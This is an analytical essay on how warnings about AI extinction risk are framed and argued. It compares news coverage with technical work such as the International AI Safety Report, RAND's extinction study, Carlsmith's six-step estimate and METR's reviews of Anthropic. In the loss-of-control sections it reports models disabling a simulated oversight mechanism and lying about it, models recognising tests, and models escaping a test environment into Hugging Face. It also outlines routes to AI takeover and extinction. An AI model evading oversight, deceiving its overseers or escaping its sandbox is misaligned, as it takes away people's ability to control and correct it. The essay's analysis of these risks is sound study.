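However, lack of space is a poor excuse for not naming the threat. "AI-designed viruses" is no longer than "the dangers of AI". Axios fitted biological weapons, cyberattacks and crippled infrastructure into a short news item, though a short item can't easily explain how any of these could lead to extinction.

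Interviewers also affect what an audience hears. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists repeat round percentages and seldom ask for evidence. Jones asks of Coxon's fear, "How might that happen, exactly?", a question any interviewer had time to ask. But the same short piece calls the existential threat "very real" and mentions rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure, without explaining how either would happen.

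None of this fully separates the effect of the format from that of the speaker, since people who agree to a three-hour interview presumably have more to say than people who don't. A better test would compare the same speakers across posts, television interviews and podcasts, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Must a warning name a mechanism?

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, that they are superintelligent and that nobody can unplug them. Marcus argues that someone still has to explain how this would lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species", and has never seen anyone do so "with nuance and sophistication". The word "complete" matters because a war or a pandemic could kill billions of people and still leave survivors in remote places.

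Yudkowsky and Soares had offered an answer a year earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, will lose. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. In the same way, they argue, people can foresee that they would lose to a superintelligence without foreseeing how. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents this loss of control as the "one easy call" in an otherwise hard-to-predict future.

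The point about chess is correct, and chess players have a formula for it. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. It works because the ratings summarise the results of a great many earlier games.

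Chess supports only part of the book's argument, though, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody builds an AI that is better than people at achieving goals of almost any kind.
2. Its goals don't include human welfare, because developers can't specify what such a system will pursue.
3. It wants resources that people need, which puts it in conflict with them.
4. The stronger side wins, by whatever route.
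5. Humanity loses what it needs to live and dies out.

The analogy is about step 4, and even there it assumes that both sides start out even. If Stockfish starts with too few pieces, an ordinary club player will beat it. A new AI system might have great advantages, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, but it would also start out on computers that people own, using electricity that people supply. We can't learn from chess how strong its starting position would be, because that depends on facts about the world.

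Step 5 also needs a separate argument. The rules of chess define losing as being checkmated, and Stockfish has no aim other than checkmate. If the analogy holds, it shows that a superintelligence would achieve its goals. Whether everyone would die depends on what those goals were and whether people could survive without the resources it took to achieve them.

Yudkowsky and Soares do give a reason for step 5, the competition for resources, which is already a mechanism in outline. Their book also includes a detailed story of one possible disaster, which, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they offer only as an example. Marcus knows the story and finds it unconvincing. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the whole case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". So the two sides disagree about how detailed a warning's mechanism must be and whether this one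 is any good, not really about whether a warning needs one.

A good reason not to demand too much detail is that every step added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. A critic who refutes one scenario has therefore ruled out only one route to extinction. If there were 50 separate routes, each with a probability of 0.2%, no single one would frighten anybody, but the total would be 10%, about the figure Evan Hubinger gave.

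But that total is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it. Someone who says there are many routes without working out any of them is adding up unchecked probabilities. Unlike alternative routes, the book's five steps must all hold, so doubt about any one lowers the probability of the conclusion.

Marcus infers from the lack of a convincing route that people needn't worry about this scenario. This assumes that if a route existed, somebody would probably have found it by now. The assumption is fair for threats that people understand well, but weaker for an opponent more capable than everyone who has looked. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the objection this way, but if failing to find a route never counts against their claim, hardly anything could count against it before somebody builds the machine.

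Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus also expects AI to cause loss of life and thinks that letting companies police themselves leaves infrastructure vulnerable. His position is consistent. People already know how a failed power grid kills hospital patients, so a warning about it can leave that step out. Nobody has seen software destroy the species that made it, so a person who predicts this has more to explain.

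### What doctors knew about smoking

Smoking is the standard example of a correct warning that came before its mechanism. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported on 649 men with lung cancer and 649 men with other illnesses, whom interviewers had questioned in British hospitals. Two of the lung-cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer:

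(647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14

Doll and Hill couldn't say which substance in the smoke was responsible or what it did to the lungs. Some biological evidence came early, in 1953, when experimenters produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice. But researchers didn't show until 1996 that a chemical derived from tobacco smoke attaches to a tumour-suppressing gene at the same points where lung tumours often have mutations.

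If doctors had waited for that level of detail, they would have kept quiet for more than four decades while smokers died. Tobacco companies exploited the missing detail, insisting that statistics alone proved nothing. A strict rule that every warning must include a mechanism would have helped the companies.

The statistics did need defending. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much such a gene would have to explain. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it, with p₁ larger. Let a be the cancer rate without the gene and b the extra risk that comes with it. If smoking itself is harmless, then

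smokers' rate / non-smokers' rate = (a + p₁b) / (a + p₀b) ≤ p₁ / p₀

So if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. Nobody had found such a gene. Cornfield's team had made the rival explanation look very unlikely without knowing what smoke does to a cell.

However, the smoking example doesn't support the chess argument, because Doll and Hill had patients to count, and nobody can compare civilisations that built a superintelligence with civilisations that didn't. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Researchers could measure smokers' vulnerability from death rates without knowing the biology. People who warn of extinction usually state the exposure, which is everyone,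 but Benthall complains that they give the hazard only as "AI", which is too imprecise. There is also no death rate from which to estimate the vulnerability.

Researchers could build a partial record for AI by counting how often models break out of test environments, as OpenAI's did before they got into Hugging Face, and checking whether more capable models do it more often. If they do, that would resemble the finding that heavier smokers get more lung cancer. It could support the early steps of the argument, though not the last, even if nobody understood why the models behaved that way.

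A warning without a track record has to rely on its mechanism, so Marcus is right to ask for one here, though not every warning needs one. Even a plausible mechanism wouldn't show that the warning is correct. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. Each step of the reasoning made sense, but a 1989 trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

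How much explanation a warning needs also depends on the remedy. From 1966, American cigarette packets carried the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It mentions no disease or causal steps, and a coder might well class it as an unspecified threat. It was enough for a smoker deciding whether to quit, since quitting works however smoking causes harm. Whether milder remedies worked depended on the details. Low-tar cigarettes, for example, failed to make smoking much safer, partly because smokers inhaled more deeply.

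Yudkowsky and Soares propose a coordinated halt to the development of superintelligence, the equivalent of a smoker quitting. If the halt held, it would block even the routes to disaster they had failed to predict. Anyone who prefers a narrower measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or limiting what AI agents can do online, has to know which route it is supposed to block. But the world would give up far more than a smoker does, because the technology might cure diseases, so people can reasonably ask for more evidence before they agree to a halt.

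### When the speaker withholds the steps

Sometimes a speaker knows how the harm would come about and chooses not to say. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

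The statement lacks two parts of the grid for reading warnings, the steps to harm and the evidence. It still isn't alarmist by the definition used here, because its wording is as restrained as its explanation. The companies said that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to these standards, and said they would complete their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than originally planned.

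The reason for secrecy is strong, because attackers could follow a published method for breaking a code. They would know where to look from the algorithm's name alone. System operators don't need the details to protect themselves, because the replacement relies on different mathematics.

The public also had confirmation from outside the companies. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told journalists two days earlier that the discovery was "new" and "valid", and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. This is useful support but not a fully independent check, because the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't name the algorithms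 either.

Withholding the details makes it harder for some people to work out whether they are in danger. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, but the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect it, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out. The same newsletter describes two official notices from 2 December that seem to conflict. In one, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true of a serious flaw that very few people can exploit, but a reader without the details has to guess. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents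 no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent, but that judgement depends largely on trusting the companies.

The companies could have broken a test key chosen by outsiders, which would have proved their ability without publishing a method. They presumably didn't because it would also have revealed which algorithm was weak.

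People who warn of extinction sometimes have a similar reason for silence. Nobody should publish a recipe for a pandemic to make a warning more convincing. But the outline of an AI-assisted biological attack has been in the news for years, so the danger of publishing a recipe doesn't explain why a warning would fail to mention biology at all. It also doesn't prevent insiders who rely on what they have seen in unreleased models from showing the evidence to an outside body, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they took their cryptographic findings to the US government.

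## How technical analyses describe the same dangers

A technical risk analysis systematically assesses a danger's pathways, likelihood, severity, uncertainty and safeguards. Several analyses cover the dangers that Coxon and Hubinger warned about, and they give readers far more to check than a post or headline can. But they aren't always calmer in tone, and most don't fully explain how the harm would happen.

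### How people could lose control of an AI system

More than 100 experts, some nominated by governments, contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026). Its section on loss of control defines this as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user doesn't meet this definition, because its owner can switch it off. The section also excludes a slower process in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually stop running things themselves.

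Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would allow the outcome to happen:

1. **Capability.** The system can undermine human control. It would probably need to carry out long plans, deceive people, recognise when someone is testing it and keep running when someone tries to shut it down.
2. **Propensity.** It tends to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because somebody told it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend.
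3. **Opportunity.** People have put it somewhere it can do harm.

Propensity is probably the hardest of these to picture, since nobody sets out to build a disobedient machine. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

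A system's opportunity to cause harm depends on ordinary business decisions, such as whether to connect it to a power grid or let it make payments. An agent that can rent computers online has a chance to copy itself, while a customer service chatbot doesn't. A regulator could restrict those permissions without knowing whether the system has bad goals, so this is an option even for someone who thinks alignment is hopeless. The warning "AI could kill us all" doesn't identify any measure like this.

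In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves.

That conclusion quickly became dated. In February, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task they could handle had been doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold per year. A few months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. People regained control, so the break-in doesn't meet the definition, but the models got much further than those in the February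 report's laboratory cases, which typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it could end in extinction, and they attribute the disagreement to different expectations about the three conditions. This explanation is more useful than an average probability would be, but they give no probability of their own and don't say how many experts hold each view.

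People who only read the news may see little of this. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology site heise, reports that autonomous systems have improved, "although the risk of loss of control still exists". The article had many other risks to cover, but it did not specify this danger, which its source had defined with some care.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Bengio and colleagues mention extinction as the worst outcome that some experts expect, but their section on loss of control doesn't explain how people would die. A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for national security work, examined that question in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could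 cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

They hypothesized that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out, then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They considered three possible routes to extinction.

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.
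- **Engineered pandemics.** A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The team thought that something deadlier was possible, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off.
- **Malicious geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable. Deliberately filling the atmosphere with much more powerful greenhouse gases might not, and The Sociable quotes the RAND report calling this a "true extinction threat", although it is unclear what AI would contribute.

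According to Vermeer, an AI would have to do four things to succeed by any of these routes: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help it while hiding the plan from them, and keep itself running without people to maintain it. The team judged that an AI that did not do all four would fail, but could not rule out that somebody would build one that did.

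RAND's list of four requirements comes close to the explanation Gary Marcus demanded from people who predict extinction. It doesn't settle his argument with Yudkowsky and Soares, though, because they would reject the first requirement, that the machine has the objective of killing everyone. In their account, people die as a side effect of the competition for resources. If that is possible, RAND's list makes extinction look harder than it is. But a machine without that objective has no reason to hunt down the last isolated survivors, so it is harder to explain why nobody would be left.

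The study offers limited comfort because it covers only human extinction. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count. The team also examined each route to extinction separately, but people who had survived a pandemic might not survive whatever came next.

ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* made a technical study sound more reassuring than it was. Its headline included the words "AI probably won't kill us all". According to the article, Vermeer considers extinction highly unlikely, but the study doesn't support the "probably" because it never estimated how likely an AI is to try to cause extinction. The article's summary also lists climate change among the unlikely routes, which is correct for ordinary warming but omits the team's concern about geoengineering.

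### Six probabilities in place of one

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of the whole chain of events, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about what will have happened by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

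| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would allow it to do | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that will, but that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
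| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The figures are Carlsmith's personal judgements, as he stresses, but he gives reasons for them, and some of the claims are quite definite. The damage in row 4, for instance, is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost.

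Carlsmith's estimate also accounts for safeguards. He puts row 5 at only 40% partly because a disaster on that scale might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He adds that such a response could fail if AI improves too fast for anyone to learn from the early accidents, or if careful companies lose out to competitors that skip expensive precautions.

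Readers who disagree with one row can change it and recalculate the total. Someone who thinks trustworthy systems will be very hard to build might raise row 3 from 40% to 80%, which doubles the total to 10.3%. Lowering row 3 to 10% reduces the total to 1.3%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, without saying which rows he had changed. Changing the first row alone would not have been enough, because even complete certainty that people will be able to build such systems would raise the product only to 7.9%. His original 5% wasn't very stable either. When he entered low and high values for the rows, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

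Even with numbers that unstable, the six estimates show what people disagree about better than a single p(doom) does. Someone who thinks powerful AI is almost inevitable but fairly easy to make safe might put the rows at 95%, 95%, 15%, 65%, 60% and 95%, and would also end up at 5%. If both this person and Carlsmith learned that row 3 was definitely true, Carlsmith's total would rise to 13% and the other person's to 33%. Their shared p(doom) of 5% would not reveal that they would respond so differently to the same news.

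Carlsmith's revised estimate and Hubinger's are both above 10%, but Carlsmith's is the probability that humanity permanently loses power by 2070, not that everyone dies. Some or even most people might survive such a loss.

Dividing up the argument also lets researchers collect evidence on one part at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched Carlsmith's premises with a list of narrower claims, including that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models regularly recognised test prompts as tests. Part of that forecast had therefore been observed, although recognising a test falls far short of seeking power.

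### How multiplying can mislead

Multiplying is the correct way to combine conditional probabilities, but people are not very good at estimating them. Carlsmith discusses several ways his method could go wrong and cites Yudkowsky, who calls this problem the "multiple stage fallacy".

It is hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that making AI safe is either hard or easy, with even odds, and that a disaster takes three steps. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is the case might give every step 50% and multiply:

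0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

The right answer is the average of the two cases:

(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%

The naive figure is about a third of the true one. Once the first step has happened, the problem is probably hard, so the second step should have a probability of 82% and the third 89%. Someone who estimates each step from today's standpoint will miss this.

The result can also depend on how many steps the argument is divided into. Many people are reluctant to give any future event a probability above 90%. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%, so a sceptic could make almost any danger look remote by dividing the argument into more steps.

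A third difficulty is that the conclusion may come true even if one of the steps doesn't. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the cases his six claims leave out. He excludes people who use AI to seize power for themselves, so his figure isn't an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

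As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. Using fewer steps also has a drawback, because a single overall guess may depend on just as many assumptions that readers can't see.

None of these problems justifies ignoring the steps, and not all of them show that the true risk is higher. Carlsmith also mentions two reasons to suspect his estimate is too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody had discussed, and most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it.

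### When the technical work is alarming or incomplete

Carlsmith's language could appear in a campaign leaflet. He describes building agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire" and calls the chance of catastrophe "disturbingly substantive". This isn't clearly alarmist by the definition used here, because he includes dozens of pages of explanation. But a coder who measured only tone could easily classify it with Coxon's posts.

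Technical reviewers can also conclude that risk is low for reasons that offer limited reassurance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from misalignment of its models was low as of July, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

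These findings are consistent, because a model that can't cause a particular harm is safe in that respect for now, however it was trained. Of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report*, the reviewers' reassurance rests mostly on capability, which AI companies are spending enormous sums to increase. Their "low" rating therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and would need to be checked again for later ones.

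A newspaper that quoted only "low" or only "far from adequate" from this review would mislead its readers. Both points can fit in a headline. Mowshowitz (2026) used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It omits the reason the risk is low, but someone who reads only the heading still learns that METR had doubts about how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

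The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change before publication.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examines Anthropic's assessment of the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR had much more access for this second review. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

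The public can't check much of the evidence behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable if rapid progress is itself the danger, but the redactions also protect the company's lead. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

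In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, "to put it generously". Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on the tests. More broadly, Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject that still needs research.

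In these documents, "low risk" is a judgement that informed people have made from incomplete evidence, unlike in a report on radiation, where someone has measured a dose and compared it with a limit. The numbered sections and careful definitions make the weak points easier to find, but they can also make a guess look precise, as a percentage can.

### One danger in three texts

The table applies the five-part grid to a headline, a campaign slogan and a technical passage about AI escaping human control. The headline is CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The slogan is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The technical passage is the summary that opens the loss-of-control section of the *International AI Safety Report*. As before, no second coder has checked this reading.

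| Part of the grid | CBS News headline | Book title | Summary by Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Missing: only "AI" | Partly stated: somebody builds "it", meaning superhuman AI | Stated: systems with advanced abilities, more likely if their goals conflict with people's |
| Steps to harm | Missing | Missing | Partly stated: they evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures |
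| Who suffers, and how badly | Stated: all humans die | Stated: everyone dies | Partly stated: humanity, with outcomes up to marginalisation or extinction |
| Likelihood and date | Partly stated: above 10%, no date | Partly stated: certain if it is built, no date | Partly stated: experts disagree and the timing is unclear, but current systems can't do it |
| Evidence | Partly stated: one researcher's opinion | Missing | Partly stated: early signs in current models, without details |

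The technical summary explains much more about how the danger would arise, but unlike the headline, it gives no number. The slogan is the most definite of the three about likelihood, the point on which Bengio and colleagues are least sure. In the row on steps to harm, even the technical summary stops once the systems have escaped control. Like Coxon's posts, it doesn't explain how people would then die. The RAND study and Yudkowsky and Soares's full argument cover that step.

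Some of the contrast comes from length. The title has six words and the headline twelve, while the summary has just under 300. No headline could include all of that, although Tom's Hardware did include the ten-year period that CBS left out of its headline. The whole summary would fit easily in a news story, and a reporter who used only the three conditions would have told readers more about the mechanism than most of the coverage of Hubinger's post did.

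Three hand-picked texts can't establish how news and technical writing differ in general. None of the content analyses of AI news discussed earlier also applies its coding scheme to technical reports. Allaham and colleagues made a partial comparison by sorting news articles into risk categories taken from a database of earlier, mostly specialist lists, but they didn't examine how fully either kind of text explained a danger. Singer and Endreny compared news stories directly with the studies those stories cited, but they did so in the 1980s and for other hazards.

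This gap would not be very hard to fill. Researchers could collect news stories about the *International AI Safety Report*, the RAND study and METR's reviews, and pair each story with the passage it describes. Two coders would then mark the five parts of the grid in both texts, rate the strength of the wording separately, and report how often they agreed. Comparing the stories with summaries of similar length would keep the technical texts from scoring higher merely because they are longer. The researchers should remove the publishers' names before coding, because a coder who knows that a passage comes from RAND may judge it more generously.

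## What AI companies gain and lose from warnings

Readers also judge a warning by who gives it, and critics distrust warnings from companies that sell AI. They say the warnings benefit these companies by advertising the product's power, inviting rules that big firms can afford and rivals can't, and drawing attention away from harm AI is already doing. Each of these claims depends on a different audience reacting in a particular way, though people often lump them together as "it's just marketing".

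### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts what a technology's makers claim about its power, and so advertises those claims. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to warnings of AI doom. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In the example, Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is building technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public about this power is repeating Meta's sales pitch.

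Vinsel mainly targeted outside critics. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, extends the argument to insiders such as Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes that "if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio argues that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation.

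For this to work on investors, a warning has to raise their opinion of the technology by more than it raises their fear of losing their money. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average, that makes it worth $1 trillion. A warning persuades the investor that the technology is stronger than it looked, and the 10% becomes 12%. It also suggests a 5% chance that a disaster or a ban will wipe out the company's value anyway:

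0.12 × 0.95 × $10 trillion = $1.14 trillion

The theory that AI companies use warnings as a sales pitch depends on how much the warnings raise a company's value and how likely a disaster or ban is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is worth $1 trillion without a warning and $1.2 trillion with one, unless a disaster or ban makes it worthless. The warning pays off only if the chance of that is below about 17%. At 20%, the company's expected value is $0.96 trillion, so the warning has backfired. Nobody seems to have published a study that measures how warnings affect investment or how capable people think AI is.

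The indirect evidence is mixed. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. A successful sales pitch would be expected to raise them, though shares fall for many reasons. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because the company must weigh humanity's long-term benefit against shareholders' interests. Companies' advertisements also differ greatly from the warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. If warning of extinction helped sell software, one would expect the advertisements to at least hint at it. Before ChatGPT, news articles that quoted only people with a stake in an AI product also mostly stressed benefits.

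Researchers could test the effect on investors fairly easily. In an event study, they would estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then check whether it did better or worse than expected in the days after a warning. Anthropic had no listed shares when Coxon resigned, but it has had them since November. An experiment would isolate the warning's effect better. Researchers would give investors the same description of a company with and without a warning of catastrophe, then ask how capable they think its product is and how much they would invest.

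### Rules that rivals can't afford

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends rules or regulators to serve its own interests. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term in November 2026 for Amodei's proposals. These included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training.

The economic logic is sound within limits, because much of the cost of complying with a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $20 million in under three hours. A start-up with yearly revenue of $40 million would spend half of it on compliance.

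But legislators can exempt start-ups. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A law like that gives Anthropic little protection from small firms, although it could still burden a competitor that is catching up. Regulatory capture can explain the warnings only if the companies also expect the rules to burden their rivals more than themselves, and if the warnings help bring about those rules rather than harsher ones.

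Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, makes a narrower accusation, that Anthropic wants regulation but wants to keep control of it. Lansing points out that the company endorsed SB 53 after opposing SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic has quietly promoted its own federal bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. That threshold is high, but the government could block Anthropic's models too.

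*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays accusations that Anthropic lobbied against independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. If the accusations are accurate, they count against the simplest version of the capture theory, because a company that wanted costly rules to drive out its rivals wouldn't lobby to make them less costly. They fit Lansing's version better, since a company may reasonably expect some regulation and prefer a mild law that it helped to write.

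Anthropic told investors that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also wrote that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and could go on to impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". These statements deserve more weight than a blog post because they come from a legal document, but a claim that something "could" happen is easy to defend. They show that Anthropic sees a downside, but not that it expects the downside to outweigh the gain.

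Whether a rule is good doesn't depend on whether regulatory capture produced it, so critics can object to a bad rule without proving capture. A seat-belt law, for example, would save lives even if a seat-belt manufacturer had written it.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

Writing in The Intercept six days after Coxon resigned, Lennard argues that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms already known. She doesn't try to guess what executives really believe, but she finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

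In the Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects to how the industry has set the terms of debate. Reporters assume that the people who make the technology know best what it will do, so even a critic who disputes the odds of extinction is answering the question AI companies posed. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on how a society would respond to an emergency, or on which harms deserve attention first.

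The warnings can displace other concerns only if attention to one AI risk leaves people with less attention for others. A frightening story about extinction may instead make a reader more worried about AI in general, and so keener to restrict chatbots for children. In a survey experiment, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. Counts of news coverage also suggest that the warnings have not displaced most other harms, with AI's environmental impact as the main exception.

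Lennard's own examples also fit the theory poorly. Opposition to data centres spread during three and a half years of prominent extinction warnings. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic would list public hostility to its product and to data centres as a key risk. If the warnings were meant to distract the public, they haven't worked well. Opposition might have grown even faster without them, and they may have distracted parliaments and government offices, where a small staff can work on only so many AI bills. Surveys of readers can't measure that.

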